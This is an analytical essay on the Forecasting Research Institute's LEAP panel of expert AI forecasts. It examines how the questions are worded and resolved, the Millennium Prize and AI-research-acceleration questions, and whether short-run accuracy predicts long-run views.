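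A bigger difficulty is that each scenario combines capabilities that may develop at different speeds. In the eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. This is more than the slow scenario requires but well short of the five-day jobs in the moderate one. Progress in robotics could easily be behind progress in software, and progress in writing ahead of it.

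Two panelists could then agree on every fact about AI in 2030 and still vote differently, because one cares more about robots and the other about research. Such differences lower *a* and raise *b* in the formula above, which makes it harder to infer a panelist's view of AI from a forecast of the vote.

Adding more scenarios would cover more combinations but make a long question longer. Separate questions about single capabilities seem more promising. For example, Karger and colleagues asked how likely the median member of an expert panel would be to agree in 2030 that one commercial robot could do at least four out of five household chores with a success rate above 99%. The answer would still depend on a panel's judgement, but the panel would have much less to interpret.

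### How the panel settles its own questions

FRI will settle most of LEAP's questions with published data, such as FrontierMath scores. For the others, it relies on people's answers, which it can use in several ways.

The simplest is a later vote, as in the scenario question. FRI used a variant in the eighth wave, when it asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a strong professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Unlike the 23%, this is a probability, because a majority either will agree or won't, but it is the probability of that agreement rather than of AGI itself.

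FRI plans to run LEAP until at least mid-2028, two and a half years before the scenario vote and 72 years before the end of the century. To hold a vote after the panel ends, FRI will have to bring it back or recruit another one. If it recruits a new panel, the current panelists are forecasting the opinions of people FRI hasn't chosen yet.

Even if the panel survives, its membership will change. If 90 of 300 panelists would choose "rapid" and 30 of those 90 leave while everyone else stays, the share choosing "rapid" falls from 30% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind. FRI's weights would correct for this only if the people who left differed from the rest in age, profession or another trait that FRI uses for weighting.

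When the missing fact is a quantity, FRI can score the old forecasts against estimates panelists make when the forecast date arrives. This method, called dynamic resolution, is its backup plan for the question on AI-assisted working hours. The estimates should be better than the forecasts, because people usually know more about the present than they once knew about the future. But both can share a bias. If experts overestimate how much other people use AI because they use it constantly themselves, a forecast that was too high will match an estimate that is also too high and earn a good score.

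Other methods can score forecasts before the date arrives. In reciprocal scoring, panelists predict the median answer that a separate group will give to the same question, and the closest predictions get the best scores. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 4% chance of some catastrophe by 2100. If the other group consists of careful forecasters with the same evidence, the panelist's best guess is that they will also say 4%, so the panelist can expect to score best by giving their real estimate. But if the panelist has found evidence that the others have missed, and now thinks the chance is 10%, they can still expect to score best by answering 4%.

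In choice matching, panelists choose an answer and also predict what share of the panel will choose it. Their reward depends partly on the accuracy of their own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same answer.

Suppose a panelist thinks the slow scenario fits best and predicts that 40% of the panel will agree. People often give higher estimates of how common an opinion is when they hold it themselves, so the panelist expects others who choose "slow" to predict about 40% too, and those who choose another scenario to predict that only about 20% will choose "slow". Since the panelist believes 40% is right, they expect the "slow" group to be the most accurate and have a reason to give "slow" as their honest answer, even if most of the panel chooses something else.

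This works only if people who share an opinion also have similar expectations about how the panel will answer. A panelist who favours "slow" but realises only 20% of the panel will agree could earn more by choosing a different answer and joining people whose predictions look more accurate.

All these methods carry some risk of rewarding panelists for agreeing with one another. This matters a great deal for LEAP because FRI wants to use accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve attention. A panelist who scores well may be good at guessing colleagues' opinions but less good at predicting the technology. Deliberate manipulation is a smaller concern. One vote among 277 experts changes the result by less than half a percentage point, so panelists gain little by voting to make their own forecasts come true.

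FRI could check for the problem by scoring these questions separately from those settled by outside data. If the same people did well on both, predicting the panel's answers accurately would look like a useful sign of real forecasting skill.

Asking people about their colleagues can also have an advantage. One reader noted under titotal's post that researchers sometimes ask what other people think because respondents are more willing to attribute an embarrassing opinion to others than to admit to it. Employees of an AI company might find it easier to predict that colleagues will be disappointed with progress in 2030 than to predict disappointing progress themselves.

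### From open answers to a forecast of agreement

The questions on AI's cognitive limitations show a better use for a forecast of opinion. Besides naming the main limitations of AI in 2025, panelists in the first wave predicted which ones experts would name by 2030. FRI grouped the replies into seven:

- made-up facts and other inaccuracies
- shallow reasoning
- a lack of long-term memory
- a limited ability to generalise
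- limited awareness of its own thinking and limited ability to keep learning
- limited ability to act in the physical world
- limited ability to work with other AI systems

The second wave's forecasts of what share of experts will call each one serious in 2030 don't have to add up to 100%, because an expert can call several serious.

A percentage makes more sense here than in the scenario question. Whether a limitation is "serious" is a matter of judgement, so how many panelists agree is worth knowing in itself, and readers are less likely to mistake the percentage for the chance of an event. Using the panelists' own replies also reduces the risk that FRI's staff will leave out something the experts care about.

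The list can still become outdated, because it can't include a problem that nobody notices until 2028. Standards may also rise as people rely on AI for more important work. A system that invents one fact in every thousand answers might seem excellent in 2025 but dangerous in 2030 if hospitals depend on it by then. More experts might then call inaccuracy a serious limitation even though AI had become more accurate.

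When comparing experts with the public, Murphy and colleagues average the seven forecasts and treat lower expected agreement as a sign of faster progress. This assumes that standards stay the same, and it gives robotics as much weight as accuracy. They do the same with barriers to AI adoption, another list that FRI built from open-ended answers in one wave and turned into forecasts of agreement in the next.

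### The scenarios as conditions

FRI used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts in the ninth, tenth and February 2026 waves. In February, for example, LEAP's median expert predicted US economic growth of 2.3% a year in 2030 if AI progress was slow, 3.0% if it was moderate and 4.0% if it was rapid. Without these conditions, the median forecast was 2.7%.

The tenth wave applied the method to AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 95 if it was rapid. Some other forecasts barely depended on the pace of AI progress. Across most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for average life satisfaction worldwide in 2040 was 5.5 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, up slightly from 5.44 in 2025.

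The ten-year gap in life expectancy may not be the effect of AI alone, because it compares two imagined worlds that may differ in other ways. A world with rapid progress might also have richer governments or more money for medical research to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute is cautious about this in its post on the ninth wave, writing that the conditions "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. The slow scenario also includes AI, so the gap leaves out whatever AI contributes there.

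These forecasts avoid the confusion over shares and probabilities, but FRI will still have to decide which scenario came true before it can score them. Suppose the vote in 2030 is 45% for moderate progress, 35% for rapid and 20% for slow. If FRI goes by the most common choice, the forecasts for slow and rapid progress will never be scored, even though most of the panel chose one of those two. This could easily happen, because LEAP's experts expected the panel to choose moderate progress most often.

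The question has therefore changed form twice, from a share of votes to a probability in the economic survey, and then to an assumption behind other forecasts. The scenario descriptions seem to have changed much less. The slow scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey matches LEAP's first wave word for word. The one small difference is in the reliability rule, which compared AI with human professionals in 2025 in the first wave but leaves out the year in the later survey.

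The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the tenth wave keeps the 2030 date and the labels "slow" and "rapid", but omits the full descriptions, which are on LEAP's website. Comparing this wave's results with earlier ones requires checking those descriptions first, because the text may have changed even though the labels haven't.

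## A question that turns on its wording: the Millennium Prize Problems

Panelists can be unsure what would count even when FRI relies on an outside institution for the answer. In the second wave, FRI asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each one. When FRI asked, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

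### The criteria

Under the criteria that Murphy and colleagues print in full, the answer is yes if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. To judge whether the help was substantial, FRI would consult five mathematicians who specialise in the solved problem's field. A majority would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is no.

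These rules are more careful than most, but they don't specify whether a solution counts when the institute acknowledges it or only when it awards the prize. The two can be several years apart. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the institute convenes a committee to decide on the prize only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world have broadly accepted it. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

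FRI told panelists in its background text that Perelman solved the problem in 2002, which suggested the looser reading. The text linked to the institute's website but didn't mention the waiting period.

### Disagreement about AI and about the question

The table shows the experts' forecasts beside those of Dan Mayland, the superforecaster and co-author of the working paper, who explained his reasoning to Reynolds.

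| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

The rationales show that panelists interpreted the question differently. According to Murphy and colleagues, those with high forecasts tended to count AI's assistance as substantial if it meaningfully sped up joint work by humans and AI, while those with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that humans couldn't have made. Many of the low forecasters also assumed that the two-year wait had to end before the deadline, and argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, however good AI became.

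Suppose two panelists agree that there is a 30% chance that someone will publish an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. A panelist who thinks publication is enough will answer 50% for 2030. A panelist who thinks FRI will wait for the prize can't go above 30%, because a solution published after 2028 would come too late to win it by the end of 2030. Their answers differ by at least 20 points, even though they expect the same from AI.

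The wording can also hide disagreement. Mayland took "solved" to mean that the institute's conditions for the prize had been met, and still gave 40% for 2030, so he must have seen at least a 40% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028. If the experts around the 20% median were forecasting an announcement by the end of 2030, they disagreed with him about AI much more than the 20-point gap suggests.

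Comparing the three deadlines gives a rough idea of how much the waiting period mattered. The survey closed in mid-September 2025, so a prize by the end of 2027 would have required publication within three and a half months. Anyone who applied the rule should have given a probability close to zero, as Mayland did. Yet half the experts gave 10% or more and a tenth gave about 45% or more, so many of them either didn't know the rule or didn't think it applied. The experts' answers were most spread out for 2040, where the wait makes little difference, so most of the long-range disagreement must have had another cause.

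Some of the disagreement was clearly about AI. Panelists who gave high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One mathematician who gave a low forecast thought current AI could apply known techniques but had shown no sign of the creativity these problems need. Another panelist thought there was at most a 60% chance that any of the conjectures could be solved at all, which is a view about mathematics more than about AI.

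Rationales are useful for finding such differences but poor for measuring them, because a panelist who doesn't mention the waiting period may have missed it or may have thought it irrelevant. The link between optimism and a broad reading is also hard to interpret. A broad reading raises a forecast, but someone who already expects a lot from AI may also find that reading more natural.

FRI could test how much the waiting period explains the disagreement by asking forecasters one extra question: whether a computer-checked proof would count before the institute had awarded a prize. It could then compare the forecasts of people who said yes with those of people who said no. If the forecasts within each group were nearly as spread out as the whole panel's, the waiting period would explain little of the disagreement.

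### The schools question

Misreadings were a bigger problem for the third wave's question about AI in schools. FRI had asked what percentage of weekly teaching hours American school students would spend, on average, using AI tutoring or teaching tools at the end of 2027 and 2030. It dropped the question from its analysis because of what Murphy and colleagues call "substantial misinterpretation".

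The background material probably added to the confusion. No official figure existed for hours of AI use, so FRI instead gave figures for the share of students who used AI: 75% worldwide had tried it, and 49% in another survey used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week. A hurried panelist could easily have forecast a percentage of students instead of a percentage of hours. If half of all students used AI for two hours of a 28-hour week, the correct answer would be 3.6%, but someone thinking of students would answer 50%.

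A mistake like that makes the answers almost useless. An answer of 50% to the schools question could come from someone who expects AI to do half of all teaching, or from someone who expects half the students to use a chatbot for a few minutes. On the Millennium question, a higher number at least always means a greater chance of success with AI's help, however the panelist defines success.

FRI's backup plan here was again dynamic resolution, but that wouldn't have solved the problem, because panelists could have repeated the mistake when they estimated the current figure.

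### Does the Riemann proof count?

A hard case for the Millennium question has already come up. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

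FRI's criteria call for human testimony about AI's role, and Alpöge has provided it. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

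Five specialists would probably find that contribution original and important. They might have more trouble deciding whether Alpöge could have managed without it, because there is no readable version of the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that his attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the length is also an argument for AI's importance, as Williams thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than humans have ever written.

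It is less clear whether the Clay institute has reported a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it also says that a rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come, and defends taking time over the evaluation. 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題とは* (2026), a Japanese guide to the prizes, reports that the institute's list still had the Riemann hypothesis under "Unsolved" in November.

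The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, may be a better candidate. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news in September that the problem "has apparently been settled". FRI could reasonably treat that as a credible report and then consider how much AI had helped. But the institute's wording was cautious, and by December it was referring to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

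The criteria mention a report but not a prize, so the natural reading is that a plain statement from the institute before the end of 2027 would be enough. The answer would then be yes for all three dates. But FRI published Mayland's stricter reading in Reynolds' interview without disputing it, so other panelists could fairly expect FRI to wait for the prize.

If FRI does wait, the answer for 2027 will be no. The answer for 2030 will depend on whether a journal publishes one of the solutions by the end of 2028 and the Clay Mathematics Institute then acts quickly. If the award took as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the prize for the Riemann hypothesis would come in 2034.

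The wording could also be hard to apply to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory behind elementary particles. A solution must show that the theory is mathematically sound and that the masses it predicts have a lower limit above zero. If an AI system proved only the first part, that shouldn't count on either reading, because the institute set the two parts as one problem. It could count later, though, if a mathematician proved the second part without AI and relied on the AI system's proof for the first. FRI's five specialists would then have to decide whether proving one of the two parts was substantial assistance.

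A tighter question can avoid some of these problems but usually creates others. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, which removes the waiting period and the panel of specialists. But the Riemann proof would probably not count as independent, since Alpöge guided the search, and many people would find it odd to say that AI hadn't yet solved a Millennium problem. FRI could instead ask separately for the date of a verified proof, the date of a prize, and the size of AI's contribution.

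### The Brier score

FRI scores probability forecasts like these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is 10% and the event happens, the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
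| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

(Some researchers also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score without changing the ranking.)

Like pinball loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a panelist believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*², which simplifies to *q* × (1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The reported number affects only the second term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

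The Brier score squares errors, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Mayland told Reynolds that finding the two-year rule was satisfying because it let him go close to zero for 2027 and improve his score. Moving from 10% to 2% improves the score by about 0.01 if the answer is no and worsens it by 0.15 if the answer is yes. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a yes is below 6%. Mayland needed to be very sure of how FRI would read its own criteria, as well as of how mathematics would develop.

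FRI's ruling could affect the scores more than any development in mathematics. The next table gives average scores across the three deadlines for someone who entered the experts' medians, for Mayland, and for someone who answered 50% every time.

| Answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Experts' medians | Mayland | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| No, yes, yes | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
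| No, no, yes | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

All three rows are consistent with the proofs announced in 2026. If FRI accepts a statement from the institute in 2027, the experts' medians will score much worse than a forecast of complete uncertainty. If the institute doesn't award the prize until the 2030s, the same forecasts will look excellent.

### What one outcome can show

A yes for 2027 would show that anyone who answered 0% was wrong, and it would be evidence against answers of 10%. Suppose an observer initially thinks the true chance was either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. After a yes, the observer should consider 90% nine times as likely as 10%.

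That is evidence about only one question, though, so it is little help in judging who forecasts well in general. Someone who answers 90% to every question would also score 0.01 on this one. Over ten questions where only one of the events happens, that person would average 0.73. A forecaster who answered 10% each time would average 0.09, despite scoring 0.81 on the event that happened.

The three deadlines aren't independent tests either, because a yes for 2027 means a yes for 2030 and 2040. A single proof, and a single decision by FRI about what counts, could settle all three.

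Readers also can't tell from the score whether a forecaster understood AI or the question's rules. If FRI waits for the prize, Mayland's 2% for 2027 will earn a nearly perfect 0.0004, even though AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. Reading the rules closely is a forecasting skill, but a policymaker who wants to know how quickly AI will improve should read Mayland's rationale before relying on his score.

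## Asking whether AI will speed up AI research: the fourth wave

AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments. Some experts believe this will make AI improve much faster, because better systems will do more of the research that produces their successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next advance easier. FRI designed the fourth wave, which ran in November and December 2025, to collect forecasts about this feedback loop.

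A single question about whether the loop will happen would be hard to settle, because people could still disagree about it in 2030. FRI asked about things it could measure instead. For the claim to be true, at least four things have to happen:

- AI becomes good at the tasks that make up AI research.
- Companies give those tasks to AI, so that the same number of staff get more done.
- The extra work produces better AI sooner than people would have managed alone.
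- The better AI speeds up the next round of research by enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder.

All of this also takes money and computing power. The table shows where the five questions described by the Forecasting Research Institute fit in.

| Question | Part of the claim | Starting figure | Forecast dates | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Skill at research tasks | About 7% | 2026, 2030 | 14%, then 33% |
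| Share of new hires at the top 15 tech companies with up to a year's experience | AI doing the work of staff | 7% | 2026, 2030, 2040 | Close to 7% throughout |
| Valuation per employee at top AI companies | Output per worker, and money | $14.2 million | 2026, 2030, 2040 | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| First year with three tiny companies worth $10 billion each | AI doing the work of staff | – | Any year | 2032 |
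| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres | Computing power | 36 GW in 2024 | 2026, 2027, 2030 | 92 GW in 2030 |

The programming scores come from the test's published results. The data-centre definition and starting figure come from the International Energy Agency, which counts sites of at least 100 megawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't name a source for the hiring and valuation figures in its post. For these figures, someone will also have to decide which companies count as "top" in 2040.

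Superforecasters mostly gave answers similar to the experts'. They expected 86 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030 and thought entry-level hiring would recover slightly more by 2040, to 10% of new hires compared with the experts' 7.8%.

### A programming test with 15 hard problems

LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests and adds new ones regularly. FRI asked forecasters how accurate the best AI system would be on the hard problems, since a system that can solve them may also be able to help improve AI. The median expert's forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Superforecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave a central forecast of at least 60% for 2030.

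The test is too small for those percentages to be as precise as they look. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems when FRI asked, and that the four leading models had each solved one. The median expert was therefore predicting about two solved problems in 2026 and five in 2030.

Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the experts' central forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the deadline, so some late respondents may have known about it.

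The record may have risen further within weeks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average but still much too low. He thinks one of his mistakes was to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

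The resolution rule also favours high forecasts. FRI has ruled that the answer can't now be below 33%, though later sets of problems may be harder, so a model needs to do well on only one set. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems, independently of the others. It has a 16% chance of solving at least five. If it gets a new set every quarter, its chance of doing so at least once in a year is 51%, even if it never improves.

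Luck is a poor explanation for the actual jump, though, because a model with a one-in-15 chance of solving each problem would solve five or more in only about one of every 450 sets.

### Ten billion dollars and five employees

FRI also asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees each would first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The threshold is in 2025 dollars, so inflation won't make it easier to reach, and requiring three companies means a single outlier isn't enough to resolve the question.

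To meet the threshold, each company would have to be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the starting figure for top AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted ten-person companies worth a billion dollars, which is only $100 million per person.

Even so, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by the end of 2032. The superforecasters' median date was 2033 and the public's was 2031. The public's date was the earliest, which is unusual because the public usually expects slower AI progress than the experts do. In all three groups, the median forecast was a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

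A company could meet these conditions without AI doing much of the work. It might have five full-time employees and 200 contractors, unless FRI's full criteria exclude that. Or investors might value a start-up at $10 billion because of who founded it, before it had built anything. A yes would therefore be weaker evidence that AI is replacing staff than it first appears, and weaker still as evidence about AI research, because the companies could be in any industry.

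### Feedback loop or heavy investment?

Even if AI never contributed anything to AI research, data-centre capacity would rise if companies kept spending more on chips and staff. Models trained with more computing power would get better at programming, and investors might well value the companies more highly. A strong feedback loop would also raise all these figures, so a high forecast for any one of them is compatible with either explanation.

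The panelists' rationales show the same problem. Some attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

The valuation question is especially hard to interpret because its answer is a ratio. A rise from $14.2 million to $20 million per employee could mean that the companies became 41% more valuable with the same staff, or that they kept the same value and cut their staff by 29%. The second would be better evidence that AI was replacing workers, though companies also cut staff when they have hired too many.

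The hiring question has a similar weakness, because the share of new hires with little experience could stay at 7% even if a company cut all its recruitment by 90%. The share had already fallen from 15% in 2023, and some panelists thought the wider economy mattered more than AI. The question also covers all new hires, most of whom probably don't do AI research.

Combining each panelist's answers would help more than looking at them separately. A panelist who expects programming scores to rise quickly while data-centre capacity grows slowly must expect most of the progress to come from something other than more computing power, such as better algorithms. FRI could look for such panelists because it has the individual answers, not just the published medians. Even this combination wouldn't prove that a panelist expected a feedback loop, because human researchers can also invent better algorithms.

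In the median forecasts, valuation per employee grows by just under 7% a year until 2030, and data-centre capacity by about 17% a year from its 2024 level. Experts therefore don't seem to have expected explosive growth. The capacity forecast is well within the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 GW. It is only a rough guide to investment in AI research, because these data centres also do ordinary cloud computing and newer chips do more with the same electricity.

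### Which figures would move in time?

The questions about staff would give little early warning of a feedback loop. Companies take time to change how they recruit, and a tiny company needs time to find customers or investors. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had still not greatly affected employment, although it was far ahead of most forecasts in programming and mathematics. The forecast dates add to the delay, so a loop that began in 2031 might not affect any of FRI's hiring results until 2040.

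Valuations can move too early instead. Investors pay for what they expect, so prices could soar years before AI speeds up research, or soar and crash even if it never does. Data centres also take years to plan and build, so capacity in 2026 and 2027 mostly reflects earlier decisions.

The programming score was the best candidate for an early sign, but models improved so quickly that one may soon solve all 15 problems, and a better model couldn't score higher. Contest problems are also short and have clear answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI researchers work towards ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is better.

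A more relevant test would use longer projects, as the eighth wave's question about the length of software tasks does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another such test, MirrorCode, in which models write large programs without access to the original source code. The hardest would take a human engineer weeks or months. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, solving 56%, and one run lasted 19 days without human help. These tasks are much closer to a research project than contest problems are, although the model is still told what to build.

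### The missing question

None of the five questions covers the core of the claim, which is whether AI progress will speed up and how much of any speed-up will come from AI doing the research. AI could win every programming contest and replace half of all junior staff without making AI research much faster, if the main limit on research were the computing power needed for experiments.

FRI already had experience asking about acceleration. In a pilot survey published three months before the fourth wave, METR (2025) worked with FRI to question ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

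The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

Tripling the pace takes much more than tripling each year's growth, because this kind of growth compounds. As an invented example, suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, with computing power growing fourfold and algorithms becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Over six years, effective compute would have grown a millionfold. Fitting that growth into two years would take a thousandfold increase each year. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, algorithms would have to become 250 times as efficient every year.

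This makes the question much better at distinguishing a feedback loop from heavy investment, since money alone is unlikely to triple the pace. The forecasters agreed that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR also asked what they would forecast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. By contrast, both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a test of day-long AI research tasks, partly because many already expected that by 2027. They would presumably learn even less from a high score on LiveCodeBench Pro, which doesn't test AI research.

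The groups' forecasts were far apart when they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical because they doubted that replacing the researchers would speed up progress that much. The fourth wave's questions can't show this disagreement.

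The pilot's numbers are uncertain because it had only 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the definitions differently. Resolving the pilot's question would also require an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models were equally capable. FRI may have preferred the fourth wave's questions because outside data can settle them, but they cover less of the claim.

Even if AI progress measurably sped up, that wouldn't prove that AI had caused the acceleration. In April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast as before. At roughly the same time, companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to rely more on training by trial and error. A new method that people invented could explain the whole change.

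After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record rose in a straight line, at about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. This fits a strong feedback loop less well, because a strong loop should make the line steeper over time. A weak loop could still be present, since AI may be helping just enough to offset research getting harder.

A slowdown in spending could help FRI separate the two explanations. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest cloud companies' investment is on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026, so they may not be able to keep increasing it at the same rate. FRI could ask panelists how fast the index would rise if that spending stopped growing for two years. Panelists who think investment drives progress should expect a sharp slowdown, while those who believe in a strong feedback loop should expect a much smaller one. To find out who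 is making the progress, FRI would also need to ask something like what share of the algorithmic improvements in a new model came from AI, which only the companies could answer and might not want to disclose.

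## What a forecaster's record shows

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hopes that accuracy on near-term questions will show whose long-range forecasts deserve attention. In its post on the fourth wave, FRI says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate panelists and seeing "what they believe about other topics". It had already tried something similar with forecasts from 2022, and the results weren't encouraging.

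### The 2022 tournament

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, according to a post on X by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). An earlier forum post, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters instead. The tournament had 172 questions on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with dates from a few years ahead to 2100.

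FRI took participants through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risks would come to agree more if they argued for long enough. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

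A forecaster's track record might settle a disagreement that argument can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Wrong in opposite directions

Four of the resolved questions were about what AI would achieve. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

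| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages depend heavily on QuALITY. Without it they fall to 6.3% and 18.3%, although the experts still come out well ahead.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The superforecasters caught up partly because their forecasts about green technology were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year,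 while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The superforecasters, who expected slower change, did worse on AI and better on hydrogen. An overall score combines the two, so a policymaker who used it to choose advisers on AI could easily pick someone who forecast hydrogen very well but AI poorly.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores change faster, and a LEAP panelist who assumed no change on FrontierMath would have done far worse than the experts' median forecast.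 FRI could still score a trend line on every LEAP question and report how many panelists beat it, since a panelist who does worse than the trend line hasn't shown much insight into AI, however well they rank against colleagues.

### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

FRI also divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

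Choosing the people who forecast well over three years would hardly have changed the 80-year forecast, because optimists and pessimists had equally good records. Those people may turn out to be better at forecasting over 80 years too. FRI compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody will know how accurate the long-run forecasts are until much later.

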